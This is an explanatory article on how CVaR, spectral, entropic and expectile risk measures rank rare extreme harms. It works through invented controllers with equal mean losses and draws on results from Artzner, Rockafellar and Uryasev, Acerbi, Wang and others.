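# How CVaR, spectral, entropic and expectile risk measures rank rare extreme harms

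## What does it mean for a risk measure to rank rare harms?

A risk measure turns a distribution of possible losses into one number, so that a bank, an insurer or an engineer can say which of two uncertain prospects is worse. The average loss and the worst possible loss are both risk measures. Most of the theory was developed in finance, where regulators have to decide how much capital a bank should hold against its positions. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules on bank capital, replaced a measure that lacks one of these properties with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which has all four. CVaR is the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst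 5%. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, cite the Basel decision as a precedent for robotics, where a failure can injure people and designers still mostly use the average cost or the worst case.

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst share it covers, so it can give the same score to a system that fails severely and one that occasionally fails catastrophically. Spectral, entropic and expectile risk measures weight bad outcomes in other ways, and some of them score the two systems differently. The differences appear in losses that are both large and rare, where intuition is weakest, so it helps to define the terms and choose some numbers first.

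### The tail of a loss distribution

Let the loss X measure the harm an outcome does, with larger numbers for worse outcomes. A loss distribution gives the possible losses and their probabilities. A quantile is the loss that a given share of outcomes does not exceed. For example, if the 99% quantile of a delivery robot's repair bill per trip is 200 euros, the bill is 200 euros or less on at least 99% of trips. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond a high quantile, and the tail fraction α is its share of all outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

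This example uses four invented controllers, programs that could each run the same machine. Every run ends with either no loss or one of the losses below.

| Controller | Possible losses on each run | Chance of any loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with probability 1% | 1% | 1 |
| B | 1,000 with probability 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| C | 10,000 with probability 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |
| D | 60 with probability 0.9%, 460 with probability 0.1% | 1% | 1 |

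All four have the same mean, although C can do a hundred times as much harm in one run as A. Averaging multiplies each loss by its probability, so a loss that is ten times as large but a tenth as likely adds the same amount to the mean. *Tailoring to the Tails* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) starts from the fact that two distributions can have the same mean and very different tails. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that any passenger would be comforted to hear that a car does not crash on average.

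Looking at a single high quantile makes things worse here. The 99.5% quantile is 100 for A, 60 for D, and 0 for both B and C, because B and C finish without loss in more than 99.5% of runs. Ranking the controllers by this quantile would make A look the most dangerous and C look free of risk. In finance the quantile is called value-at-risk, and the Basel Committee gave it up. Föllmer and Weber (2015) object in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that it can miss considerable risks beyond its threshold.

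The worst possible loss does separate the controllers, at 100 for A, 460 for D, 1,000 for B and 10,000 for C, but it doesn't depend on probability. A controller that loses 10,000 once in a trillion runs would score the same as C. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car built to avoid every possible crash would never leave the garage. The useful measures lie between the mean and the worst case.

### Four axioms

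Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms with a fictional agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever goes wrong. This deposit is the risk measure ρ(X) of the robot's loss X. The four axioms of Artzner and colleagues, written for losses, constrain how the agency may set deposits.

- Monotonicity: if X is no larger than Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A car that costs less than its rival in sunshine and also in rain cannot need the larger deposit.
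- Translation: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c. A fixed toll of 5 on every trip raises the deposit by exactly 5.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two robots that work side by side never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.

Quantiles fail the last of these. Suppose that two robots each lose 100 with probability 0.8%, independently. The 99% quantile of each robot's loss is 0, so neither needs a deposit on its own. The chance that at least one of them loses 100 is about 1.6%, so the 99% quantile of their combined loss is 100, and together they need a deposit of 100.

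The third axiom, positive homogeneity, is the most contested. It implies that if a position is acceptable, every multiple of it is too, however large, which Föllmer and Weber call questionable from a financial point of view. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which keep the idea that diversification should not add risk but don't require exact scaling. The same doubt applies to harm. Risk should scale exactly when only the unit of account changes, but it may not when the actual damage is multiplied by a hundred, and the axiom treats both cases the same way. The entropic risk measure does not satisfy this axiom, which explains much of its behaviour on rare harms.

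All the measures compared here are law invariant, a property that is not among the original four. This means that their scores depend only on the distribution of losses. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, two outcomes are equally likely, and a robot that loses 1 in the first and 10 in the second must score the same as a robot that loses 10 in the first and 1 in the second. This is a real restriction when the losses are harms to people, because the score cannot reflect who is harmed or under what circumstances.

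### A worst average over altered probabilities

Every coherent measure has a second description, and it explains more about rare harms than the axioms do. Take a set 𝒬 of probability distributions over the same outcomes. Compute the average loss under each of them and keep the largest:

ρ(X) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X].

Any rule of this form is coherent. An average under one fixed distribution satisfies all four axioms, with equality in the fourth, subadditivity. The largest average over a set of distributions still satisfies the first three. It also satisfies subadditivity, because no single distribution can give X + Y a higher average than the highest average of X plus the highest average of Y. Conversely, every coherent measure can be written as the largest average over some set of distributions. With infinitely many outcomes, this holds under technical conditions, and a supremum may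 have to replace the maximum. Föllmer and Weber interpret the distributions in the set as plausible models of the world, which serve as stress tests.

Controller A's average loss is 1 under the original probabilities. If the set contains a distribution in which A fails 5% of the time, the score is at least 5, and if it contains one in which A fails on every run, the score is 100. The mean corresponds to a set containing only the original distribution, and the worst case to a set containing every reweighting of the possible outcomes. Coherent measures differ in how far they let the probability of a bad outcome rise. CVaR caps the factor by which any outcome's probability may grow, and other measures cap the total distance between the altered distribution and the original one.

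A person can use the altered probabilities without believing them. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) use the term "hallucinated ambiguity" for the case where someone knows the distribution but evaluates it as though it were in doubt, to build in caution. Other people really do doubt the distribution, because extreme events are infrequent and a finite sample can easily have a lighter tail than the process that produced it. The two motives are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same for both.

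### The weight of a single rare event

The simplest harm is a loss of 1 that occurs with probability p, with no loss otherwise. We call its score, g(p), the rare-event weight. Under the altered-probability reading, g(p) is the highest probability that 𝒬 allows for an event whose original probability is p. Because of law invariance, g depends only on p, not on the particular event. Fröhlich and Williamson study g as the "fundamental function" of a risk measure.

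Positive homogeneity does the rest. A loss of size L with probability p is L times the unit loss, so a coherent measure scores it as

L · g(p).

The mean has g(p) = p, and the worst case has g(p) = 1 for any p above zero. Every other coherent, law-invariant measure has a curve between these two. A, B and C each have a single possible harm, so their scores are 100·g(1%), 1,000·g(0.1%) and 10,000·g(0.01%). How a measure ranks the three depends only on how quickly g shrinks as p falls.

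g(p) cannot shrink faster than p. If outcomes are fine-grained enough, an event of probability 1% can be split into ten separate events of probability 0.1% each, so subadditivity gives g(1%) ≤ 10·g(0.1%). Multiplying both sides by 100 gives A's score on the left and B's on the right. The same argument shows that B's score is at most C's. So A ≤ B ≤ C under every coherent, law-invariant measure, which leaves open only whether the inequalities are strict and how wide the gaps are.

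### The rarity test and the spread test

The rarity test is whether the score rises from A to B and from B to C, as failure becomes ten times rarer and ten times worse at each step.

The spread test compares A with D. Both fail in 1% of runs, with an average loss of 100 per failure. In D, however, one failure in ten causes a loss of 460 and the other nine cause a loss of 60 each. Statisticians call this change a mean-preserving spread because it makes the outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. The test isolates a measure's response to variation in severity among one system's failures, which the rarity test mixes with the effect of frequency.

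A must also score no higher than D. The 1% of runs in which D fails can be split into ten equal parts, giving ten versions of D, each with the loss of 460 in a different part and a loss of 60 in the other nine. All ten have the same distribution and therefore the same score. Their average is a loss of (460 + 9 × 60)/10 = 100 in every part, which is controller A. By subadditivity and homogeneity, the score of this average cannot exceed the average of the ten scores, which is D's score. Föllmer and Weber state the general result that any convex measure, coherent or not, that depends only on the distribution is consistent with second-order stochastic dominance, the ordering under which a mean-preserving spread is never an improvement. B is a mean-preserving spread of D, so the complete order is A ≤ D ≤ B ≤ C.

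The table gives the scores under four rules. The third is a coherent measure that Fröhlich and Williamson work out. It limits the squared upward changes in probability, and for small p its rare-event weight is p + √p.

| Rule | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.5% quantile | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared-change budget | 11 | 16.6 | 32.6 | 101 |
| Worst case | 100 | 460 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

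Under the budget rule, A's probability can rise from 1% to 11%, a factor of 11, and C's can rise from 0.01% to about 1%, a factor of 101. Both have an expected loss of 1, so these factors are also their scores.

The two tests are related, but neither replaces the other. D loses 60 in every failure and a further 400 in a tenth of them, so subadditivity caps its score at 60·g(1%) + 400·g(0.1%). If a coherent measure ties A with B, then g(0.1%) is a tenth of g(1%), the cap becomes 100·g(1%), and D also ties with A. A tie between A and D does not imply a tie between A and B. Expectiles, which balance expected losses above a value against expected shortfalls below it, can give A and D the same score while scoring the three controllers in the rarity test differently.

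### Why the ranking is a value judgement

Scoring C or D as strictly worse than A is a value judgement about harm, which a risk measure can express but not prove. The plain mean satisfies all four coherence axioms and law invariance, yet it gives all four controllers the same score, so coherence alone cannot establish that C is worse. In the certification story, the deposit depends on the agency's attitude to risk, and a risk-neutral agency would ask for the same deposit in each case. Fröhlich and Williamson accept that people may rationally differ in such attitudes. They also show that combining several risk measures by an objective rule does not remove the need to choose, because there are essentially as many legitimate rules as there are measures.

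There is a reasonable case for being indifferent between A and C. Over a million runs, A would fail about 10,000 times and C about 100 times, and each would do about a million units of harm in total. If the loss scale already records everything that matters, including whatever makes a catastrophe worse than many separate accidents, then putting extra weight on the tail counts that added harm twice. But a loss of 10,000 in one run may differ from a hundred losses of 100, because it can overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage or end the series of runs before the averages even out. One could try to include these effects in the loss numbers and keep using the mean, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this soon becomes "cost function hacking", and that careless shaping of the costs can make a robot behave irrationally.

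Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the loss numbers already include. Distrust of the probabilities is a separate reason for caution, and often a good one in practice, but it does not apply to these four controllers because their probabilities are exact by construction.

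## Why does CVaR treat severe and catastrophic failures alike?

CVaR averages the losses in the worst α share of outcomes, and an average does not change when some losses grow and others shrink by the same total. Replacing many severe failures with one catastrophe therefore leaves CVaR the same if the total loss is unchanged and the changes stay within that worst share. Controllers A, B, C and D have the same mean loss and fail in at most 1% of runs, so at α = 1% all four have a CVaR of 100.

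### From one quantile to an average of quantiles

The worst share begins at value-at-risk (VaR), the quantile at level 1 − α:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest m for which P(X ≤ m) ≥ 1 − α.

JP Morgan released VaR in 1994 as part of its RiskMetrics toolbox, and it soon became the industry standard (Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari, 2018, *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*). VaR doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile, which traders can exploit. Yamai and Yoshiba, in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk under Market Stress*, retell an example in which a trader buys one option that limits moderate losses and sells another that adds to extreme ones. The trade can lower VaR to any chosen level while increasing the potential for a large loss.

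CVaR, also known as expected shortfall or Tail-VaR, averages VaR over every tail fraction up to α:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du.

At α = 1%, the worst 1% of D's runs consists of the 0.1% that lose 460 and the 0.9% that lose 60. Their average loss is 0.1 × 460 + 0.9 × 60 = 100. For B, the worst 1% consists of the 0.1% of runs that lose 1,000 and another 0.9% that lose nothing, so the average is also 100.

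Including runs without any loss among the worst 1% works better than the alternatives, though it may seem odd. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines CVaR as the average of the losses at or above VaR, and assumes for simplicity that no single loss value has a positive probability. None of the four controllers meets this assumption. Their VaR at 1% is 0, so "at or above VaR" covers every run, and the average is 1 for all of them. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 100 for A and D, 1,000 for B and 10,000 for C. That version breaks monotonicity, although it appears to pass the rarity test. Suppose B develops an extra fault that causes a loss of 1 in another 0.05% of runs. B is now worse, but the average of its losses above zero falls from 1,000 to about 667.

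Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several such definitions and found that one of them, the average of quantiles given above, is coherent for every distribution. When many outcomes share the loss at the quantile, this version counts only enough of them to fill the worst share. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk, describes this by saying that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at VaR. The distinction matters when reading other work, because many practitioners use the name expected shortfall for the version that does not split the atom.

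### The same number as a lowest cost

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a second formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(X) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(X − t, 0)] }.

Suppose a robot's owner sets aside a reserve of t euros before each run. Each euro of reserve costs one euro, and each euro of loss above the reserve costs 1/α euros, which is 100 euros at α = 1%. The expression in braces is then the owner's expected cost, and CVaR is the lowest expected cost the owner can achieve by choosing t. One more euro of reserve saves (1/α) · P(X > t) euros on average, so it is worth adding as long as the chance of a loss above t exceeds α. The best reserve is therefore VaR, so minimizing the expected cost gives both VaR and CVaR.

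The formula made CVaR practical. When a sample of losses replaces the full distribution, the expectation becomes an ordinary average, and Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that a portfolio manager can then minimise CVaR by linear programming. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) later extended the theory to discrete losses, which are common because many models use scenarios and finite samples.

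The formula also explains why the four controllers tie. None of them fails in more than 1% of runs, so at α = 1% the best reserve is zero. CVaR is then 100 times the expected loss, which comes to 100 for each controller. More generally, any controller that never makes a gain and fails in at most an α share of runs has a CVaR of exactly its mean loss divided by α. When harms are this rare, CVaR ranks these controllers just as the mean does, although it was supposed to improve on the mean for rare harms.

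### Why a spread inside the tail changes nothing

Every outcome in the worst share has weight 1/α, and every outcome outside it has weight zero. In the language of altered probabilities, CVaR lets the probability of any outcome grow by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 1% the factor is 100, which raises A's chance of failure from 1% to certainty and C's from 0.01% to 1%. The rare-event weight is therefore

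g(p) = p/α for p up to α, and g(p) = 1 above that.

The tie between A and D follows from a short proof that holds for any distribution. Let v be the VaR of X, and let T be a set of the worst runs, with total probability exactly α. Every loss in T is then at least v, and every loss outside T is at most v. CVaR is the average loss over T.

The losses inside T can change in any way without changing CVaR, as long as their average stays the same and none falls below v. Losses outside T are still at most v, so T still holds the worst α share, and CVaR is still the average over T.

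Let T be the 1% of runs in which A fails. A becomes D if the loss falls from 100 to 60 in nine tenths of these runs and rises to 460 in the remaining tenth. The reductions of 40 and the increase of 360 cancel, and no loss drops below v, which is 0. A becomes B, and B becomes C, in the same way, except that nine tenths of the failures become harmless and the last tenth becomes ten times worse. The proof fails only if the change pushes some losses in T below v. Other runs then replace them in the worst share, and its average goes up.

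A limit on CVaR therefore gives only loose control over any particular catastrophe. If losses are never negative and an agency accepts only controllers with a CVaR of at most 100 at α = 1%, an accepted controller could still lose 10,000 with probability 0.01%, or a million with probability one in a million. The maximum permitted probability of a loss is inversely proportional to its size. Bignozzi and colleagues criticize the averaging on similar grounds and propose a measure that sets a separate maximum probability for each size of loss, but it is not subadditive.

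### What a smaller tail fraction does

An obvious remedy is to average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes instead of the worst 1%. The table gives CVaR for five tail fractions.

| Tail fraction α | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 460 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 460 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

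At α = 0.1%, A and D get different scores because the worst 0.1% of D's runs all lose 460, so the failures that lose 60 no longer pull the average down. A and B also get different scores. But B and C still tie, because both fail in no more than 0.1% of runs and their scores are again the mean divided by α. The region where CVaR is flat is now further out, but it still exists.

At a tail fraction of 0.01%, CVaR ranks the controllers without ties, and each score equals the controller's worst possible loss. But a controller that loses 100,000 in one run out of 100,000 also has a mean loss of 1, and it scores 10,000, the same as C. However small α is, two controllers with equal mean losses and a single possible loss each will tie whenever both fail less often than α.

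Choosing a small α to separate catastrophes from severe failures makes CVaR unable to distinguish frequent severe failures from rare ones. Once a failure's probability exceeds α, its rare-event weight is 1, and additional frequency doesn't change the score. A controller that lost 100 on every run would score 100 in each of the last four rows, the same as A, although it does a hundred times as much harm on average. At α = 0.1%, it would look ten times safer than B.

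The actuary Shaun Wang argued in *A Risk Measure That Goes Beyond Coherence* (2001) that VaR and Tail-VaR both ignore useful information in a large part of the loss distribution and therefore lack incentive for risk management. Suppose a controller loses 100 in 1% of runs and 5 in another 10%. An engineer who eliminates all the losses of 5 cuts the mean from 1.5 to 1, but CVaR at 1% stays at 100. A smaller α makes CVaR ignore more of an engineer's improvements. The tie between A and D is a related problem within the tail. CVaR at 1% includes these losses, but only through their average, so an engineer who replaces D with A gets no credit for removing the possibility of losing 460.

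### Tail risk and second-order dominance

CVaR can even rate the portfolio with the larger extreme loss as less risky. Yamai and Yoshiba of the Bank of Japan say that a risk measure has "tail risk" when it misjudges the choice between portfolios because it underestimates the risk of those with fat tails and a high potential for large losses. Their definition covers only how portfolios compare, not whether the risk score is high enough in absolute terms. In one of their examples, two portfolios cost the same, have the same expected payoff, and each have about a 99% chance of losing less than 10. The first never loses more than half its value, while the second may lose three quarters. Yet at the 99% level, VaR and expected shortfall (CVaR) are both higher for the first portfolio, even though its largest possible loss is smaller.

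The same reversal is easy to produce with controllers. A controller that loses 1,000 in 0.05% of runs and 5 in another 10% has a mean loss of 1, and its worst loss is ten times A's. The worst 1% of its runs consists of the 0.05% that lose 1,000 and 0.95% that lose 5, so its CVaR is about 55, compared with 100 for A.

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (2)*, use stochastic dominance to study when a measure avoids such errors, and conclude that expected shortfall is free of tail risk under more lenient conditions than VaR. First-order dominance is the stricter relation. For losses, X dominates Y in the first order if X has no greater chance than Y of exceeding any given level. VaR never contradicts this ordering. Second-order dominance covers many more pairs. For two losses with the same mean, X dominates Y if

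E[max(X − t, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − t, 0)] for every threshold t.

The average excess above any threshold is no larger for X than for Y. *Consistent Measures of Risk* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2006) gives the definition for investment returns and two equivalent statements. One is that Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever the value of X, which makes Y a mean-preserving spread of X. The other is that every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility likes X at least as much as Y.

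CVaR respects this order, as the reserve formula shows. If X has the smaller average excess at every threshold, the owner's expected cost is no larger for X at any level of reserve, so the lowest expected cost is no larger either. Second-order dominance does not rank the controller with a CVaR of 55 against A, so that controller is not a counterexample. A has the larger average excess at a threshold of 5 (0.95 against about 0.5), but the other controller has the larger one at a threshold of 500 (0.25 against 0), so some risk-averse people would prefer A and others would not.

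Dominance does rank the original four, but CVaR at 1% gives them all the same score. This still counts as agreement because Daníelsson and colleagues call a measure consistent if X's score is less than or equal to Y's whenever X dominates Y, which rules out reversals but permits ties. Being free of tail risk in this sense is therefore a weaker guarantee than the phrase suggests. They themselves describe consistency as a minimal requirement.

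Ruling out the ties as well requires a stronger condition. In *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, Wirch and Hardy (2006) studied distortion measures, which score a non-negative loss by adding up g(P(X > x)) over all loss levels x. For example, D's score is 60·g(1%) + 400·g(0.1%). They proved that such a measure is coherent exactly when the curve g is concave, and that it scores every dominated loss strictly higher exactly when g is strictly concave, with no straight stretches. CVaR's curve consists of two straight lines that meet at α. It is concave, so CVaR is coherent, but the four controllers tie on the straight line below α.

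Considering all tail fractions together removes that line, which no single fraction does. Daníelsson and colleagues show that, when X and Y have equal means, X dominates Y if and only if X's expected shortfall is no larger than Y's at every tail fraction. Each row of the table above therefore contains part of the dominance order, and a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions can combine these parts into one score.

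Hürlimann (2004), in *Distortion risk measures and economic capital*, extends the argument about incentives by requiring that a sound measure also respect finer orders than this one. The first compares distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how far the upper tail extends. Under some further conditions, he finds that only two coherent distortion measures qualify, the mean and one of Wang's measures.

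### When equal weights are right

CVaR replaced VaR in bank regulation because, unlike VaR, it responds to severity. If every failure of A caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, its VaR at 1% would stay at 0 while its CVaR doubled. More generally, *Expected Shortfall Factor Models* (2026) explains that two distributions can share a quantile and have very different expected shortfalls if their losses beyond the quantile differ in size. Bignozzi and colleagues quote the Basel Committee's 2012 explanation that expected shortfall considers "both the size and likelihood of losses above a certain threshold". They also quote the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which argued in 2014 that Tail-VaR gives insurers an incentive to reduce even their more extreme losses, whose size does not affect VaR. This is compatible with Wang's complaint, because an insurer gains by lowering the average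 of its worst losses, but not by lowering losses outside the worst share or by making the worst ones less unequal without lowering their average.

In some settings, CVaR's equal weighting of tail losses makes no difference to the choice of portfolio. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that when losses are normally distributed and a required return constrains the choice, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio. The mean and variance of a normal distribution determine the whole shape of its tail, so two such portfolios cannot have tails with the same average but different extremes. Equal weighting becomes a problem for rare catastrophes because they do not follow this pattern.

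The more general defence is the argument for being indifferent between A and C. If the loss scale already includes severity, extra weight on the tail counts it twice. Anyone who thinks a disaster is worse than its assigned loss can transform the loss scale instead of changing the risk measure.

This is a good argument for equal weights, but it also applies to mild losses, which would make the mean over all runs the right measure. CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough?* (2014) objects that equal weights beyond the tail limit imply that the user is risk neutral there, which is inconsistent with risk aversion. A defender of CVaR has to explain why caution should begin at the quantile but not increase beyond it.

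If a lender will cover any shortfall at a fixed rate, the owner's cost has a kink at the reserve and rises in a straight line after it, so CVaR gives the correct expected cost. This assumption is plausible for a repair bill. It is much less plausible for a loss larger than the owner could ever borrow, or for an injury that money cannot repair, because each further unit of harm is then probably worse than the last.

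Doubt about the probabilities doesn't justify equal weights very well either. CVaR guards against the true probability of an outcome being up to 1/α times the estimate, with the same factor for every outcome. But in 10,000 runs, an engineer would see about 100 failures from controller A and perhaps one, or none, from controller C. The estimate for C could easily be wrong by a much larger factor, which is a reason to give rarer failures more weight.

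## How do spectral risk measures weight the worst outcomes more?

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of a distribution's quantiles in which a worse quantile gets at least as much weight as a milder one. CVaR is a spectral risk measure that weights all quantiles equally within a chosen worst share of outcomes and gives the rest zero weight. Other spectral measures keep increasing the weight within that share, so the score rises when harm shifts from many moderate failures to a rare, large one.

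Carlos Blanco and Kevin Dowd compare two portfolios in GlobalCapital's *Beyond VaR & Expected Shortfall*. At the 95%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% levels, the first has loss quantiles of 10, 13, 17, 20 and 20 million dollars, and the second has 10, 10, 10, 10 and 40 million. Expected shortfall (CVaR) weights these losses equally, so it is 16 million for both portfolios, although the second can lose twice as much as the first. If the weights instead rise in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5, the averages become 17.8 and 20 million, and the second portfolio looks riskier.

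### Three conditions on the weights

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, defined the class, and the journal version followed in 2002 as *Spectral measures of risk*. Written for losses, the definition is

M_φ(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q_u(X) du,

where q_u(X) is the quantile at level u, so that u = 0.99 means the 99% quantile. The function φ is the spectrum. Acerbi proved that the measure is coherent exactly when φ meets three conditions:

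- φ is never negative.
- φ never falls as u rises towards the worst outcomes.
- The total area under φ is 1.

Each condition is needed for one of the axioms. If φ were negative over some range of quantiles, a larger loss in that range would lower the score, which breaks monotonicity. If the area under φ were not 1, adding a toll of 5 to every trip would not raise the score by exactly 5, which breaks translation.

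A spectrum that falls as outcomes get worse breaks subadditivity. Say sunshine and rain are equally likely, and the spectrum puts 60% of the weight on the milder half of outcomes and 40% on the worse half. One robot loses nothing in sunshine and 4 in rain, so it scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Another loses 1 in sunshine and nothing in rain, so it scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Together they lose 1 in sunshine and 4 in rain, which scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, more than the 2.0 total of their separate scores. The total rises because the loss of 1 is the second robot's worst outcome, weighted at 40%, but is in the pair's milder half, weighted at 60%. Acerbi's proof uses the same reversal with four outcomes, so that it works wherever the spectrum falls.

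VaR is the extreme case of a falling spectrum, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on anything worse. Fuchs, Schlotter and Schmidt (2017) show in *On Quantile Risk Measures and Their Domain* that, among measures that average quantiles with fixed weights, only the spectral ones are subadditive. Acerbi acknowledges that Shaun Wang's work on insurance premiums contains a very similar theorem, which is older than the coherence axioms.

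### Every spectrum is a mixture of CVaRs

CVaR's spectrum is a rectangular block of height 1/α over the last α of the quantile levels. An average of several CVaRs stacks such blocks on top of one another, which produces a staircase that climbs towards the worst outcomes. With enough thin blocks, one can build any rising curve. For a smooth, bounded spectrum the recipe is

M_φ(X) = φ(0) · E[X] + ∫₀¹ α φ′(1 − α) CVaR_α(X) dα.

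The weight on each CVaR depends on how steeply the spectrum rises at that CVaR's level. Each CVaR can also be written as a minimum over possible reserve levels, so a mixture of CVaRs amounts to a penalty on the size of losses. Some methods for training sequential controllers use this penalty.

A mixture of half CVaR at 1% and half CVaR at 0.1% has a spectrum of 50 between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles and 550 beyond. It scores A at 100, D at 280, and both B and C at 550. B and C still tie because both fail in at most 0.1% of runs, where the spectrum is constant. Any mixture of finitely many CVaRs has a spectrum that is constant beyond some quantile.

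Some coherent, law-invariant measures are not spectral. Shigeo Kusuoka proved that, under technical conditions, every coherent, law-invariant measure is the largest value over a set of CVaR mixtures. A spectral measure uses a single mixture, which makes it comonotonic additive. This means that if two losses always rise and fall together, the score of their sum is the sum of their scores. Amarante and Liebrich, in *Distortion Risk Measures*, define distortion measures by this property and law invariance. The spectral measures are the coherent distortion measures that put no separate weight on the single worst possible loss.

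### The area under the spectrum

The rare-event weight g(p) follows from the definition. A loss of 1 with probability p has quantiles of 0 up to level 1 − p and of 1 above it, so its score is

g(p) = ∫ φ(u) du, taken from 1 − p to 1.

The area under the last p of the spectrum is g(p). Controllers A, B and C each lose 1/p with probability p, so each scores g(p)/p, the average height of the spectrum over its last 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The rarity test therefore tests whether the spectrum keeps rising as it approaches the worst outcome.

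Because spectral measures are distortion measures, D's score is 60·g(1%) + 400·g(0.1%), which equals 0.6 times A's score plus 0.4 times B's. D therefore scores higher than A exactly when B does, so for spectral measures the spread test gives no information beyond the rarity test's comparison of A and B.

This is not true of coherent measures in general. The squared-change budget is coherent but not spectral, and it scores D at 16.6. A spectral measure with the same rare-event weights would score D at about 19.6.

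### Three spectra and a transform

The table gives the scores for CVaR and four other measures. The last column is φ(1), the value of the spectrum at the worst outcome.

| Measure | g(p) | A | D | B | C | φ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 1% | 100p, up to p = 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Power spectrum 100u⁹⁹ | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ | 63 | 76 | 95 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Linear within the worst 1% | 1 − (1 − 100p)², up to p = 1% | 100 | 136 | 190 | 199 | 200 |
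| Proportional hazards | √p | 10 | 19 | 32 | 100 | infinite |
| Wang transform, λ = 2.326 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + λ) | 50 | 119 | 222 | 819 | infinite |

With the power spectrum, the score is the expected largest loss in 100 independent runs. This is because the chance that all 100 runs stay at or below the quantile at level u is u¹⁰⁰, and the derivative of u¹⁰⁰ is the spectrum, 100u⁹⁹. A has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, so its expected largest loss is 63. C has a chance of just under 1% of failing at least once and loses 10,000 when it does, so its expected largest loss is 99.5.

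The linear spectrum is zero up to the 99% quantile and then rises in a straight line to 200. Its score is the expected value of the larger of two losses drawn independently from the worst 1% of runs. Two draws from B's worst 1% include at least one loss of 1,000 with probability 19%, so B scores 190. Fuchs and colleagues place both spectra in one family, "expected shortfall of higher order", whose score is the expected largest loss in n draws from a chosen worst share of runs. The power spectrum uses 100 draws from all runs.

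The proportional-hazards measure, which comes from insurance, is the distortion measure that takes the square root of the probability of exceeding each loss level. Taking the square root halves the hazard rate everywhere, where the hazard rate is the proportional rate at which this probability shrinks as the loss level rises. An event with probability 1% counts as though it had probability 10%, and one with probability 0.01% as though it had probability 1%. The corresponding spectrum is 1/(2√(1 − u)), which grows without limit as u approaches 1.

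Shaun Wang proposed the last row's transform in the same 2001 paper in which he criticised Tail-VaR. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The transform converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, shifts that position by λ and converts the result back into a probability. A shift of 2.326 turns a probability of 1% into 50%. If losses are normally distributed, the score is the mean plus λ standard deviations.

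### Bounded and unbounded spectra

All four of these measures rank the controllers A, D, B, C, from least to most risky. They disagree about what happens as the harm gets rarer still. The power spectrum's scores approach 100 and the linear spectrum's approach 200, while those of the other two measures keep growing. The reason is a one-line bound. If losses are never negative and φ never exceeds φ(1), then

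M_φ(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q_u(X) du ≤ φ(1) · E[X].

Under a bounded spectrum, a loss's score is at most φ(1) times its mean. For the power spectrum, the score is the expected largest loss in 100 runs, which cannot exceed the expected total loss of 100 times the mean. Every controller with a mean loss of 1 therefore scores at most 100, whether its largest possible loss is a hundred or a billion.

A sharper bound connects these measures with CVaR. A bounded spectrum never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than φ(1), and CVaR at α = 1/φ(1) is the highest average loss possible under that limit. The power spectrum's score therefore never exceeds CVaR at 1%, and the linear spectrum's score never exceeds CVaR at 0.5%. The power spectrum separates the controllers by scoring A at 63 instead of 100, and it scores C no higher than CVaR does. Switching from CVaR at 1% to the power spectrum for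 protection against catastrophes would improve the ranking but would not make the acceptance limit stricter. An agency that accepts every controller scoring at most 100 would reject nothing under the power spectrum that it accepts under CVaR at 1%.

An unbounded spectrum has no such cap. Under the proportional-hazards weight, each tenfold step in the rarity test multiplies the score by √10, or about 3.2. A controller that loses a billion with probability one in a billion scores about 31,600, although its mean loss is 1. Under the Wang transform, the score also grows without limit, but by a smaller factor at each step. It rises by a factor of 4.4 from A to B, 3.7 from B to C, and 3.2 if the harm then becomes another ten times rarer and ten times larger.

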